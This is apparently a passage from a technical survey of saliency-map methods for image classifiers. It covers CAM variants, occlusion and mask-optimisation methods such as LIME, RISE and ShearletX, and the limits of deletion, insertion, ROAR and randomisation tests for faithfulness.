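Class activation maps tend to mark small, distinctive parts of an object, as *CAM Back Again* (2024) notes, so later localisation methods tried to make them cover the whole object. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) found no major improvement from five such methods when all were tested in the same way. In the results that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* reproduces, the original method averages 61.2 per cent over three datasets and the later ones 59.2 to 60.9. The later methods had also used a few location labels to tune their settings, and Choe and colleagues got better results by training a network directly on those labels. A follow-up, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), found only one improvement over the original on ImageNet, of 0.2 percentage points, and none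 on the other two datasets.

Work on explanations has produced many more variants. Eshghi and colleagues review 57 papers, most of which change how the feature maps are weighted. Some take the weights from methods described earlier. Relevance-CAM uses LRP, Integrated Grad-CAM averages along a path, and LIFT-CAM uses DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values. LayerCAM uses the positive gradients at individual positions and combines several layers to get finer maps. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) combines Grad-CAM with Score-CAM.

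Finer-CAM explains the difference between the scores of two similar classes, such as two species of bird, instead of the score of a single class. This improved localisation on bird and car photographs, and it works best when the two classes look alike. Because it uses a difference between scores, it should also resist Lerma and Lucas's manipulation.

Eshghi and colleagues warn that papers measure faithfulness, localisation and robustness under different protocols, so their numbers often can't be compared. Newer variants are not always better. *AgroVisNet* (2026) describes a network that recognises crop diseases. Masking the input images with each method's map reduced the network's confidence by an average of 41.5 per cent for Grad-CAM and 61.6 per cent for Grad-CAM++, where a smaller drop is better. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026),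 the drops were 53.7 and 97.4 per cent.

This measure favours broad maps because they leave more of the image visible, and the Grad-CAM maps in the sign language study were broader. But Grad-CAM also did better when the researchers removed or restored pixels in order of their rank in the map, a test that does not depend directly on the map's breadth.

Even an accurate region does not show what the network detected there, such as a colour, a texture or a shape. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) addresses this by training an extra branch of the network to imitate a model that links images with text. The branch scores a concept described in words, and the gradients of this score replace those of the class score in Grad-CAM's formula. To estimate how much the concept contributes to the label, the method masks the channels most important for the concept and measures how far the class probability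 falls.

In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that gradient and activation maps do not directly measure how parts of the image affect the output. Their method covers up different combinations of regions and runs the model on each altered image.

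## Covering parts of the image and learning masks

A simple way to find out whether a classifier depends on part of an image is to cover that part and run the classifier again. The change in the class score shows the effect directly, without a gradient at the original image or a rule for dividing relevance. Deciding what to cover is difficult because an image divided into just 64 regions has more than 10¹⁹ combinations of covered and visible regions, so every method tries only a small selection.

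### Covering one patch at a time

Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. They wanted to know whether the network located the object or relied on its surroundings. The map shows how far the class score falls at each position. If the score rises, the covered area counted against the class, perhaps because it shows something else. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found 35 pixels a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

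A grey square removes part of the image but also adds a grey object with four edges. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that uses random pixel values instead. Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, went further and treated the covered pixels as unknown. Their method, prediction difference analysis, averages the classifier's output over plausible contents of the patch:

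1. Take a patch of 10 × 10 pixels and the 14 × 14 patch around it.
2. Draw 20 replacements for the inner patch that fit the surrounding pixels, using a Gaussian model fitted to about 25,000 patches from ImageNet.
3. Run the classifier on each altered image and average the class probability.
4. Compare this average, p′, with the original probability p: log₂[p/(1 − p)] − log₂[p′/(1 − p′)].
5. Repeat this for every patch position, and give each pixel the average value of the patches that contain it.

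The logarithms make a change count for more when the classifier is nearly certain. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 gives a value of 3.5, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.51 gives only 0.5.

A patch gets a high value only if it affects the class and is hard to predict from its surroundings. Replacing a patch of blue sky with more blue sky changes little, even if the classifier uses the sky as evidence for "aeroplane".

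The maps have positive and negative values. In GoogLeNet's map for a photograph of a tabby cat, the ear was strong evidence for the class and much of the face was evidence against it. A penguin's head was evidence for the class in VGG and against it in AlexNet, although both networks gave the right label. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) also applied the method to MRI brain scans in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*.

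The Gaussian replacements are not very realistic. In *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe a photograph of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, where replacing part of the background lowered the class probability from 0.44 to 0.16, while replacing part of the bird lowered it only to 0.19. They attribute the first drop to the unnatural look of the altered image and use a neural network to generate better replacements.

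### Covering random combinations

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, covers several regions at once. It divides the image into superpixels, which are small groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It then covers random sets of superpixels, runs the classifier on each altered image, and fits a linear model that predicts the class score from which superpixels are visible. Altered images that keep more of the original count for more in the fit. Each superpixel's weight in the linear model becomes the value of all its pixels in the saliency map.

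Superpixels come from classical image segmentation, which uses only the image. The boundaries in a LIME map therefore follow edges in the photograph, and only the values depend on the classifier. If a small copyright tag falls in the same superpixel as some grass, the map gives both the same value.

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, needs no segmentation. It generates coarse random masks, enlarges them to the size of the image, and multiplies the image by each one. The map is the average of the masks, weighted by the class score the network gives each masked image. A pixel gets a high value if the score tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

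### Optimising a mask

Fong and Vedaldi replaced random masks with a search for the best one in 2017. Each pixel i has a mask value mᵢ between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). The altered image is m·x + (1 − m)·u, where x is the original and u is a fill such as a constant colour, noise or a blurred copy. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, summarise the goal as maximising

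average class probability of the altered image − λ · Σ mᵢ

The average is over random fills, and λ sets the penalty for keeping pixels. The search starts from some mask and improves it step by step, using gradients with respect to the mask, computed at many altered images. The finished mask is the map. In 2019, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi fixed the area of the mask in advance, for example at 10 per cent of the image, so that the user no longer had to choose λ.

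The table compares approximate costs for an image of 224 × 224 pixels.

| Method | What changes | Pixel value | Network runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | One square | Drop in the class score | 784 (35-pixel square, moved 7 pixels at a time) |
| Prediction difference analysis | One patch, with 20 replacements | Change in log-odds | About 925,000 |
| LIME | Random sets of superpixels | Weight in a linear model | Usually hundreds or thousands |
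| RISE | Random coarse masks | Score-weighted average of the masks | Usually thousands |
| Optimised mask | Every pixel's mask value | Final mask value | 4,800, each with a backward pass (300 steps, 16 fills) |

Zintgraf and colleagues needed half an hour per image to run prediction difference analysis on AlexNet and five hours on VGG. The figure for optimised masks is based on Kolek and colleagues' settings for a mask without smoothness constraints.

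### When either of two patches is enough

Suppose an image has three patches. A and B each show a wheel, and C shows only road. The score for "car" is 1 if at least one wheel is visible and 0 otherwise. For LIME and RISE, the table assumes that all eight combinations of visible and covered patches count equally.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering one patch at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
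| LIME | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| RISE | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Smallest region that keeps the score | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest region whose removal destroys the score | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Like the method of Liu and Wang, the sliding patch assigns no importance to either wheel, unless the patch is large enough to cover both. LIME and RISE also use images with both wheels hidden, so they give both wheels credit, as Shapley values would. RISE gives the road 0.75 because that is the average score when the road is visible, so its values are meaningful only relative to one another.

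The objective for an optimised mask equals 1 − λ if the mask keeps one wheel, 1 − 2λ if it keeps both, and 0 if it keeps neither. With λ between 0 and 1, the best mask keeps exactly one wheel, which could equally well be A or B. A blank area in such a map therefore does not mean that the classifier ignores what is there. If the mask is instead optimised to find the smallest region whose removal destroys the score, it has to include both wheels.

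Trędowicz and colleagues show fourteen ImageNet photographs with several copies of an object, such as a basket of strawberries or a row of monitors. SEAMS, their mask method, kept one copy or a few, while the gradient-based DAVE tended to mark all of them.

### Edges that the mask creates

A pixel mask can add patterns that the photograph does not contain. If a row of sky has brightness (100, 100, 100, 100), the mask (1, 0, 1, 0) with a black fill turns it into (100, 0, 100, 0), which has three edges where there were none. An optimiser can arrange such edges into a shape that the network recognises. In one example from Kolek and colleagues, an unrestricted mask for a photograph of a barn created an artificial barn. The masked image kept the class score but did not explain what in the original photograph had produced it.

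Fong and Vedaldi avoided this by optimising a low-resolution mask, enlarging it, and penalising differences between neighbouring mask values. The resulting masks are too smooth to separate fine details. For example, in a photograph of a child playing a harp, a smooth mask keeps parts of both the child and the harp.

Kolek and colleagues instead optimise a mask over wavelet or shearlet coefficients, which classical image processing uses to describe and compress images. A wavelet coefficient measures how strongly brightness changes at one place, scale and direction. The simplest wavelets describe a row of four pixels by its average, the difference between its halves, and the difference within each half. For the row of sky, these are 100, 0, 0 and 0. The differences stay at zero whatever the mask multiplies them by, so the mask can darken the whole row but cannot create an edge in it.

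Shearlets add elongated filters at many angles, so they can represent a long, slanted edge with fewer coefficients. The 1998 saliency model of Itti and colleagues uses similar oriented filters but combines their responses by a fixed formula, whereas here the classifier's output determines which coefficients stay.

CartoonX, an earlier method from the same group, masks wavelet coefficients, but its explanations can contain blurred areas that are hard to interpret. ShearletX masks shearlet coefficients and adds a penalty on the brightness that remains in the final picture, which removes these areas unless the classifier needs them. The resulting image keeps only selected edges, textures and smooth areas of the photograph. For the harp, ShearletX kept the instrument and left out the child.

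Kolek and colleagues prove that masking shearlet coefficients cannot create new edges in an idealised continuous image, and prove a similar result for wavelets. These results hold only approximately for digital images. For example, with the simple wavelets above, dropping the difference within the left half of (10, 90, 90, 90) gives (50, 50, 90, 90), which moves the edge by one pixel. The proofs also apply only to the final explanation. During the search, the program replaces removed coefficients with noise, which can add edges to the images the network receives.

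Kolek and colleagues introduced the hallucination score to measure the problem. It is the number of edge pixels in the explanation that are not edge pixels in the photograph, divided by the number of edge pixels in the photograph. If the photograph has 1,000 edge pixels and the explanation has 300, of which 50 are new, the score is 0.05. On 500 ImageNet photographs classified by ResNet18, unrestricted pixel masks had extremely high scores and smooth masks had scores close to zero. ShearletX scored slightly higher than the smooth masks on average, but its highest scores were far below those of the unrestricted masks.

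ShearletX did better than smooth masks on a second measure, the share of the class probability that the explanation retains divided by the share of the image information it retains. This is weaker evidence, because ShearletX is optimised for nearly the same quantity. One of the three versions of the measure uses the sum of the explanation's absolute pixel values, which ShearletX penalises directly. ShearletX is also slow, taking 54 seconds to produce an explanation for a small network, MobileNetV3, compared with 12 for a smooth mask, 5 for LIME and 0.13 for Grad-CAM.

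### Mask methods from 2026

SEAMS, which had the best results in the earlier comparison with AttnLRP, searches for a small mask that keeps the network's output close to its original value. It fills the rest of the image with a mixture of a blurred copy and a strongly distorted copy of the same photograph. The distorted copy discourages masks that work only because the general colours and textures are still visible. The method also learns how much of the image the mask may keep, and penalises large amounts.

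On ten images with ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, the learned budget averaged 1.7 per cent of the image, and the class probability averaged 0.93 with the rest blurred. Because the network also received the blurred photograph, Trędowicz and colleagues describe the masks as sufficient only together with the blurred fill.

Trędowicz and colleagues also compared masks from ViT-S/16 with masks from ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network. The two networks' masks had a correlation of 0.27, compared with about 0.84 for repeated runs on the same network. They conclude that the networks rely on different evidence. The result may support only a weaker conclusion because, as in the two-wheel example, both networks might accept either wheel and the search might settle on a different one for each. Agreement between repeated runs doesn't rule this out, since every run starts from the same uniform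 mask.

In the main comparison, SEAMS used 6,000 runs with backward passes per image, which took about 49 seconds. A shorter search of 600 runs took 5 seconds. On a subset of 100 images, the shorter search did better when only the top 10 per cent of pixels remained (79.6 per cent class probability, compared with 73.1) but worse in the pixel-removal test (64.9, compared with 68.3). Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the first result to the longer search's sparser masks, which rank fewer pixels.

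*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to produce the maps, which avoids a new search for every image. Its method, AHA, trains this network directly on deletion and insertion scores, which measure how the class probability changes as pixels are removed or added in the order the map ranks them. Sorting pixels has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in a value usually leaves the order the same. AHA therefore uses soft ranks during training, so that a region can be partly first and partly second. It ranks the cells of a grid rather than single pixels, and varies the grid's size and position so that the network does not learn one fixed pattern.

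The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score for the predicted class, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Higher values are better. TIS removes sets of tokens from the transformer, and MDA optimises the two scores separately for each image.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | Seconds per image (ViT-B/16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.212 | 0.296 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.369 | 0.365 | 0.251 |
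| MDA | 0.456 | 0.397 | 13.6 |
| TIS | 0.496 | 0.439 | 1.17 |
| AHA | 0.473 | 0.418 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three extra steps | 0.527 | 0.482 | 0.547 |

AHA ranks first only after three more training steps on the test image itself, using the same scores. It was not trained on another measure, the drop in class probability when the map masks the image, where a smaller drop is better. On this measure, TIS did slightly better for ViT-B/16 (11.2 per cent, compared with 12.5), and AHA did better for ViT-B/32 (7.8 per cent, compared with 9.7). AHA's maps follow object outlines closely, but this may partly reflect the second network, which builds on a large pretrained vision model. AHA also needs a separate training run for each new classifier.

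Gu and colleagues return to superpixels, dividing each image into 64. They rank these with a greedy search that repeatedly adds the superpixel that raises the score most. This search can miss superpixels that matter only in combination, so Gu and colleagues first look for a good starting set in two ways. CoPAIR tests larger areas singly and in pairs. TRACE draws random sets of a fixed size, keeps the best ones, and makes their superpixels more likely to be drawn in the next round.

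The table gives results for correctly classified ImageNet photographs. CLIP RN101 is a convolutional network trained to match images with text. Higher insertion and lower deletion scores are better.

| Network | Start of the greedy search | Insertion | Deletion | Network runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Empty | 0.841 | 0.130 | 4,080 |
| ResNet-101 | TRACE | 0.848 | 0.142 | 3,730 |
| CLIP RN101 | Empty | 0.668 | 0.046 | 4,080 |
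| CLIP RN101 | TRACE | 0.685 | 0.072 | 3,580 |

CoPAIR raised the insertion score for CLIP RN101 to 0.704, a larger gain than TRACE achieved, but slightly lowered the score for ResNet-101. TRACE raised the score for CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer, from 0.843 to 0.868.

The search maximises the score of the visible superpixels, and the insertion score averages this same quantity. The deletion score, which the search did not target, got worse for both networks in the table, and redundant evidence may explain this. In the two-wheel example, the ranking A, C, B has a perfect insertion curve because the first wheel alone is enough for a score of 1. But in the deletion test, the score stays at 1 until the last patch is removed.

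## Deletion and insertion tests

AHA trains on deletion and insertion scores, which researchers devised to compare finished maps. If a map is faithful, removing the pixels it ranks highest should lower the class score quickly. But "removing" a pixel means giving it another value, and that value affects the result.

### Flipping the pixels of a digit

Bach and colleagues used an early version of the test in their 2015 paper on LRP. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from −1 (white) to 1 (black), so multiplying a pixel by −1 flips it between black and white.

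One experiment flipped pixels in order of relevance and recorded the network's output for the true digit. Averaged over all ten digits, the output fell quickly, and the network eventually chose another digit. The output fell much more slowly when the flipping started with the pixels whose relevance was closest to zero. Another experiment mapped the evidence for "8" in images of a 3. Flipping the pixels that counted most against "8" made the network label the 3 as an 8.

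Some of the most relevant pixels were in blank areas, such as the gap on the left of a 3 that distinguishes it from an 8. Flipping only these blank pixels also lowered the classifier's output quickly. Comparing the map with the outline of the digit would have counted them as errors.

Flipping suits these images because nearly every pixel is close to black or white and so has an obvious opposite. Choosing replacement pixels is harder for photographs. Bach and colleagues warn that a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

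### The area over the perturbation curve

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs. They replaced squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours, starting with the square that the map ranked highest. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and f is the classifier's output, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) after L replacements is the average over all images of

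[1/(L + 1)] Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)].

A larger area means that the output fell sooner. The first squares count most because their effect is included in every later term.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two collections of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397. One network classified the ImageNet photographs, and another, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes. They replaced 100 squares in each image, or 15.7 per cent of its area, with random colours, and repeated this ten times with new colours.

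LRP had the largest area on all three collections, followed by the deconvnet and then gradient magnitude. On SUN397, the gradient did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 images were too unlike the network's training images, so the derivatives came from parts of the function that training had not shaped properly.

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while this test replaces whole squares with arbitrary colours, so the result does not show that the gradients were wrong. The group that ran the test had also developed LRP, but they point out that the test does not depend on LRP's conservation rule.

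The methods beat a random order by much less on scenes than on ImageNet, which Samek and colleagues attribute to cluttered scenes having evidence almost everywhere. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) also grew as a network's accuracy rose during training, so AOPC values from different networks reflect the networks as well as the maps.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the most common version of the test in *RISE* (2018), as an alternative to comparing maps with boxes drawn by people. Their two scores use only the network's output. If p is the probability of the class and d is the number of pixels in image x, the scores are:

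- Deletion = (1/d) Σᵢ p(x with its i highest-ranked pixels replaced)
- Insertion = (1/d) Σᵢ p(a fill image with the i highest-ranked pixels of x restored)

Both sums run from i = 1 to d. The fill is what replaces the missing pixels. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. For example, if the probabilities after removing each quarter of the pixels are 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0, the deletion score is about 0.125. If the probabilities are instead 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the score is 0.425.

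Deletion measures how much the network's score depends on the highest-ranked pixels, and insertion measures how much of the score those pixels can produce on their own. Some researchers also remove the lowest-ranked pixels first and check whether the score falls slowly. If both tests use the same fill, this produces the same images as the insertion test, in reverse order.

The deletion and insertion tests usually use different fills. Many studies replace deleted pixels with zeros but start the insertion test from a blurred copy of the photograph. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most studies go through the whole image, but some stop after 3.6, 30 or 50 per cent of the pixels. Two papers can therefore report different deletion scores for the same map of the same network.

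Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) found in *Making Sense of Dependence* that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. They use this to explain why RISE did best on insertion and their own method, which measures the statistical dependence between masks and the network's output, did best on deletion.

### How the fill changes the ranking

For the four-pixel classifier, with the image (3, 1, 0, 5), the weights (2, −1, 4, 0) and a score of 5, the effect of deleting a pixel depends heavily on the fill. With a fill of 0, deleting pixel 1 lowers the score to −1 and deleting pixel 3 leaves it at 5, so pixel 1 seems to matter and pixel 3 does not. With the image's mean brightness, 2.25, as the fill, deleting pixel 1 lowers the score only to 3.5, while deleting pixel 3 raises it to 14.

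The fill can also change which map scores best. The table gives the AOPC after deleting all four pixels one by one, with ties broken from left to right. Higher values are better.

| Map that sets the order | Fill 0 | Fill 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution, with a baseline of 0 | 4.6 | −3.95 |
| Contribution, with a baseline of 2.25 | 4.2 | 0.15 |
| Sensitivity | 3.2 | −5.8 |
| Contrast | 0.8 | −4.6 |

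With a fill of 0, the contrast map is clearly the worst, as it should be, since it ignores the classifier. With a fill of 2.25, it beats the sensitivity map. In both columns, the best map is the one whose baseline equals the fill. This is true of any linear classifier, because deleting a pixel lowers the score by exactly that pixel's contribution relative to a baseline equal to the fill.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all give the best possible deletion score for a linear classifier when deleted pixels are set to zero. A test with a black fill therefore favors methods that already treat black as missing information.

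Picard and colleagues also tested a ResNet50 with 11 fills and 14,000 maps. The fills included constant colours, noise, shuffled pixels and versions of the image that kept only some spatial frequencies. The ranking of the attribution methods changed greatly with the fill in the deletion test but was much more stable in the insertion test.

However, this stability is not a good sign. Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each altered image was to the network by comparing its internal representation with that of the closest training image. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from highly unfamiliar images. They argue that the score favours methods that get the network out of this unfamiliar range in the fewest steps. Most of the deletion score came from images still close to ordinary photographs. Novello and colleagues had preferred deletion because it starts from the original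 image.

A good fill would remove information and leave an image similar to those the network was trained on. None of the existing fills did both, and the ones that removed the most information produced the strangest images. The fills also weren't neutral, since the network confidently predicted a class in most cases when an image contained only fill.

Filling the deleted region with a natural background from a generative model can put the evidence back. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them, the generative model may replace deleted snow with more snow. The deletion test would then make the snow look unimportant.

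Picard and colleagues instead search for an image that sets all activations in the network's second-to-last layer to zero, and use it as the fill. This image removed information with less distortion than existing fills did. But the search may not find the best solution, and each network needs its own image, which makes scores harder to compare between networks.

The results for AHA use the insertion score minus the deletion score, but Picard and colleagues found that the ranking by this difference also depended on the fill.

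### Retraining after removal

As Sundararajan and colleagues objected, a class score can also fall because the network has never seen such an image. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to rule this out by retraining. Their test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Make a map for every image in the dataset.
2. Replace a fixed share of each image's highest-ranked pixels with a constant value.
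3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new network has seen altered images during training, so a fall in accuracy should mean the removal took away useful information. Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data, using a ranking that put the useless features first. Accuracy fell only after 75 per cent of the features were gone and the removal reached the informative ones. On photographs, they found that several popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking.

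Some well-known methods also did poorly in later experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) removed pixels in the order given by DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The retrained networks kept their original accuracy until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients did poorly, even though the method satisfies axioms such as completeness.

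ROAR takes a lot of computation. The 2019 experiment compared eight methods at five levels of removal and trained three networks for each combination, 120 in total, so it used CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination.

A more basic objection is that the retrained network is not the one the maps explain. For example, a faithful map of the Fisher vector classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag marks the tag. But a new classifier trained with the tag removed from every photograph could learn to recognise the horses themselves, and its accuracy might hardly fall. The correct map would then score poorly under ROAR.

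Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, that if several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. ROAR measures how much information about the labels remains in the images, whether or not the original network used it.

Removing pixels can also add information to an image. If a map ranks all the pixels of a handwritten 3 highest, replacing them with grey leaves a grey 3, which a new network can learn to recognize.

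*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) addresses both problems with a different fill. It estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, which makes the removed shape harder to recognise. With this fill, retraining hardly changed the ranking of eight attribution methods. The rank correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. The resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), skips retraining, so it tests the original network and needs only a fraction of the computation.

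The agreement between the two versions does not prove that either measures faithfulness, because they can share the same bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps. There was already a hint of this in the 2021 experiment on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, but the two did about equally well after the researchers smoothed their own method's maps. Blurring a finished map adds no information about the network, although it can reduce noise. Some of Grad-CAM's good results in these tests may therefore come from its low resolution.

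### Consistency from image to image

Tomsett and colleagues examined how consistent such scores are, using a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 that was 86 per cent accurate. They compared gradient size, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition and DeepSHAP, with an edge detector as a control. They replaced up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

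When the most relevant pixels were deleted first, gradient times input ranked highest if they were replaced with the average colour, and DeepSHAP ranked highest if they were replaced with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were deleted first, the order was reversed. The edge detector, which has no access to the network, ranked highest, and gradient times input ranked lowest.

Tomsett and colleagues attribute the edge detector's success to the pixels it ranks lowest, which lie in large areas of uniform colour. Filling these areas with an average colour removes little that helps to identify the object. Giving all the pixels along an edge the average colour also leaves the edge in place and changes only its contrast. This may be why deep Taylor decomposition, whose maps resemble edges, did poorly in tests that replaced the most relevant pixels first.

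Tomsett and colleagues also measured whether a test ranks the attribution methods in the same order for different images. They used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

A value of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image, and 0 means it is no more consistent than chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, for removing 100 pixels, most relevant first, and filling them with the average colour. This was partly because the edge detector consistently ranked low. Without the edge detector, the value was 0.37, or 0.13 if the pixels were filled with random colours instead.

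The average scores looked far more certain than this because averaging over 10,000 images gives narrow confidence intervals. We can know which method does better on average and still have little idea which of two maps is more faithful for a particular image, which is what a doctor looking at one scan needs to know.

The two removal orders also measured different things. For a good map, removing the most relevant pixels first should give a large area and removing the least relevant first should give a small one, so the two areas should be negatively correlated across images. The correlations were positive for every method, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for DeepSHAP. This may be because some images lose their class score easily whichever pixels are removed first, in which case the area depends more on the image than on the map.

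All these results come from a single small network. Tomsett and colleagues present them as evidence that faithfulness scores can be unreliable, and recommend repeating the checks for each new model and dataset.

### When random removal beats the map

*AgroVisNet*, the 2026 study of crop diseases, includes a case where the deletion and insertion scores support opposite conclusions about whether the maps are good. The table gives the scores for 200 test images, with a blurred copy of each photograph as the fill.

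| | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.356 | 0.340 | 0.225 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.932 | 0.925 | 0.902 |

In the deletion test, a random order beat both attribution methods by a wide margin. According to the study, this is because a leaf fills most of the frame and signs of disease are spread over it. Removing one compact region leaves most of the telltale texture in place, so the network can still recognise the disease. Insertion was therefore judged more informative for these images.

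The explanation is plausible, and it fits the small differences that Samek and colleagues found for cluttered scenes. But the network's sensitivity to noise may also have contributed. In a separate experiment, its accuracy stayed above 90 per cent for all but the strongest of five levels of blur. With added noise, it fell to 67 per cent at the third level and 20 per cent at the fifth. If the random order removed single pixels, it left sharp pixels scattered among blurred ones, much like noise, whereas Grad-CAM blurred one continuous region. The random order may therefore have outperformed Grad-CAM partly because it produced images that this network classifies poorly. Removing random patches of about the same size as the Grad-CAM regions would help distinguish the two explanations.

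The insertion result supports the maps only weakly. Restoring pixels in a random order gives a score of 0.902, and Grad-CAM improves on that by 0.03.

### Optimising the curves directly

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, start from the assumption that the curves measure something worth having and train a network to maximise the area under them. Like AHA, their method, Ra-NEM, uses a second network to produce the maps. Each training step works as follows:

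1. The second network assigns a value to every pixel.
2. The program adds random noise to the values and keeps the k highest-ranked pixels, where k is a random number.
3. It fills the rest with zeros, a blurred copy of the image or random values.
4. It runs the classifier on the result and adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the original class.

Because k is random, training improves the average over all points on the insertion curve, which is the area under it.

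Møller and colleagues tested Ra-NEM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with four classifiers. Its insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, 0.374 for integrated gradients and 0.294 for the plain gradient. Ra-NEM ranked first for three of the classifiers but fifth for VGG16, where RISE scored 0.139 higher. Ra-NEM took about 0.004 seconds per map, while RISE took almost 13 seconds.

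The next table shows the same difference between scores for one classifier, ConvNeXt, with three fills.

| Method | Random values | Zeros | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The ranking is the same for all three fills, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with the blurred copy. Møller and colleagues take the stable ranking as a sign that the results generalise. Ra-NEM trains on these same three kinds of fill, so getting the same ranking with a new kind would be stronger evidence.

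A high score for Ra-NEM mainly shows that the training worked, because the test measures what the method was built to maximise. Ra-NEM also did well on a second measure, the smallest share of the image that has to change before the classifier picks another label. For ResNet50, this was 16.8 per cent with Ra-NEM's ranking and 24.2 per cent with RISE's. But this measure also replaces pixels with zeros, so it isn't an independent check.

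Even a perfect optimiser may not find one ranking that is best at every point on the curve. Suppose region A alone gives a class probability of 0.6, regions B and C together give 1, and neither B nor C has any effect without the other. The best single region is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no ranking can be best for both one region and two. Møller and colleagues prove that maximising the area gives the best set of every size if each best set contains all the smaller best sets. They acknowledge that this condition is unrealistic for many models, and point out that anyone who shows a single heatmap for an image makes the same assumption.

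## Tests that randomise the network

Unlike deletion and insertion tests, which change the image, randomisation tests replace the network's learned weights with random ones. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that explains the trained network should look different after randomisation. The image stays intact, so the tester doesn't have to choose a fill for missing pixels.

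### Three ways to randomise

Adebayo and colleagues introduced these tests in 2018 in the paper that compared maps with an edge detector. They used three versions:

- **Cascading randomisation.** Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and make a new map. Then do the same for the layer below as well, and continue down to the first layer.
- **Independent randomisation.** Replace the weights of one layer at a time and leave the others as trained.
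- **Label randomisation.** Shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it is more than 95 per cent accurate on them. It can do this only by memorising the images, so on test images it does no better than guessing.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, in 17 blocks. It also tested Inception v4, trained on X-rays of children's bones, and small convolutional and fully connected networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

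Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps before and after randomisation using four measures. Two are rank correlations between the pixel values, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the averages, variances and covariance of small windows. The fourth is the correlation between the maps' HOG descriptors, the histograms of edge directions that Dalal and Triggs used to detect pedestrians. This correlation is high if the maps have edges in similar directions at similar places. When they compared gradient maps of 50 images with random noise, all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

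### Which maps changed

| Method | Cascading randomisation | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more fragmented |
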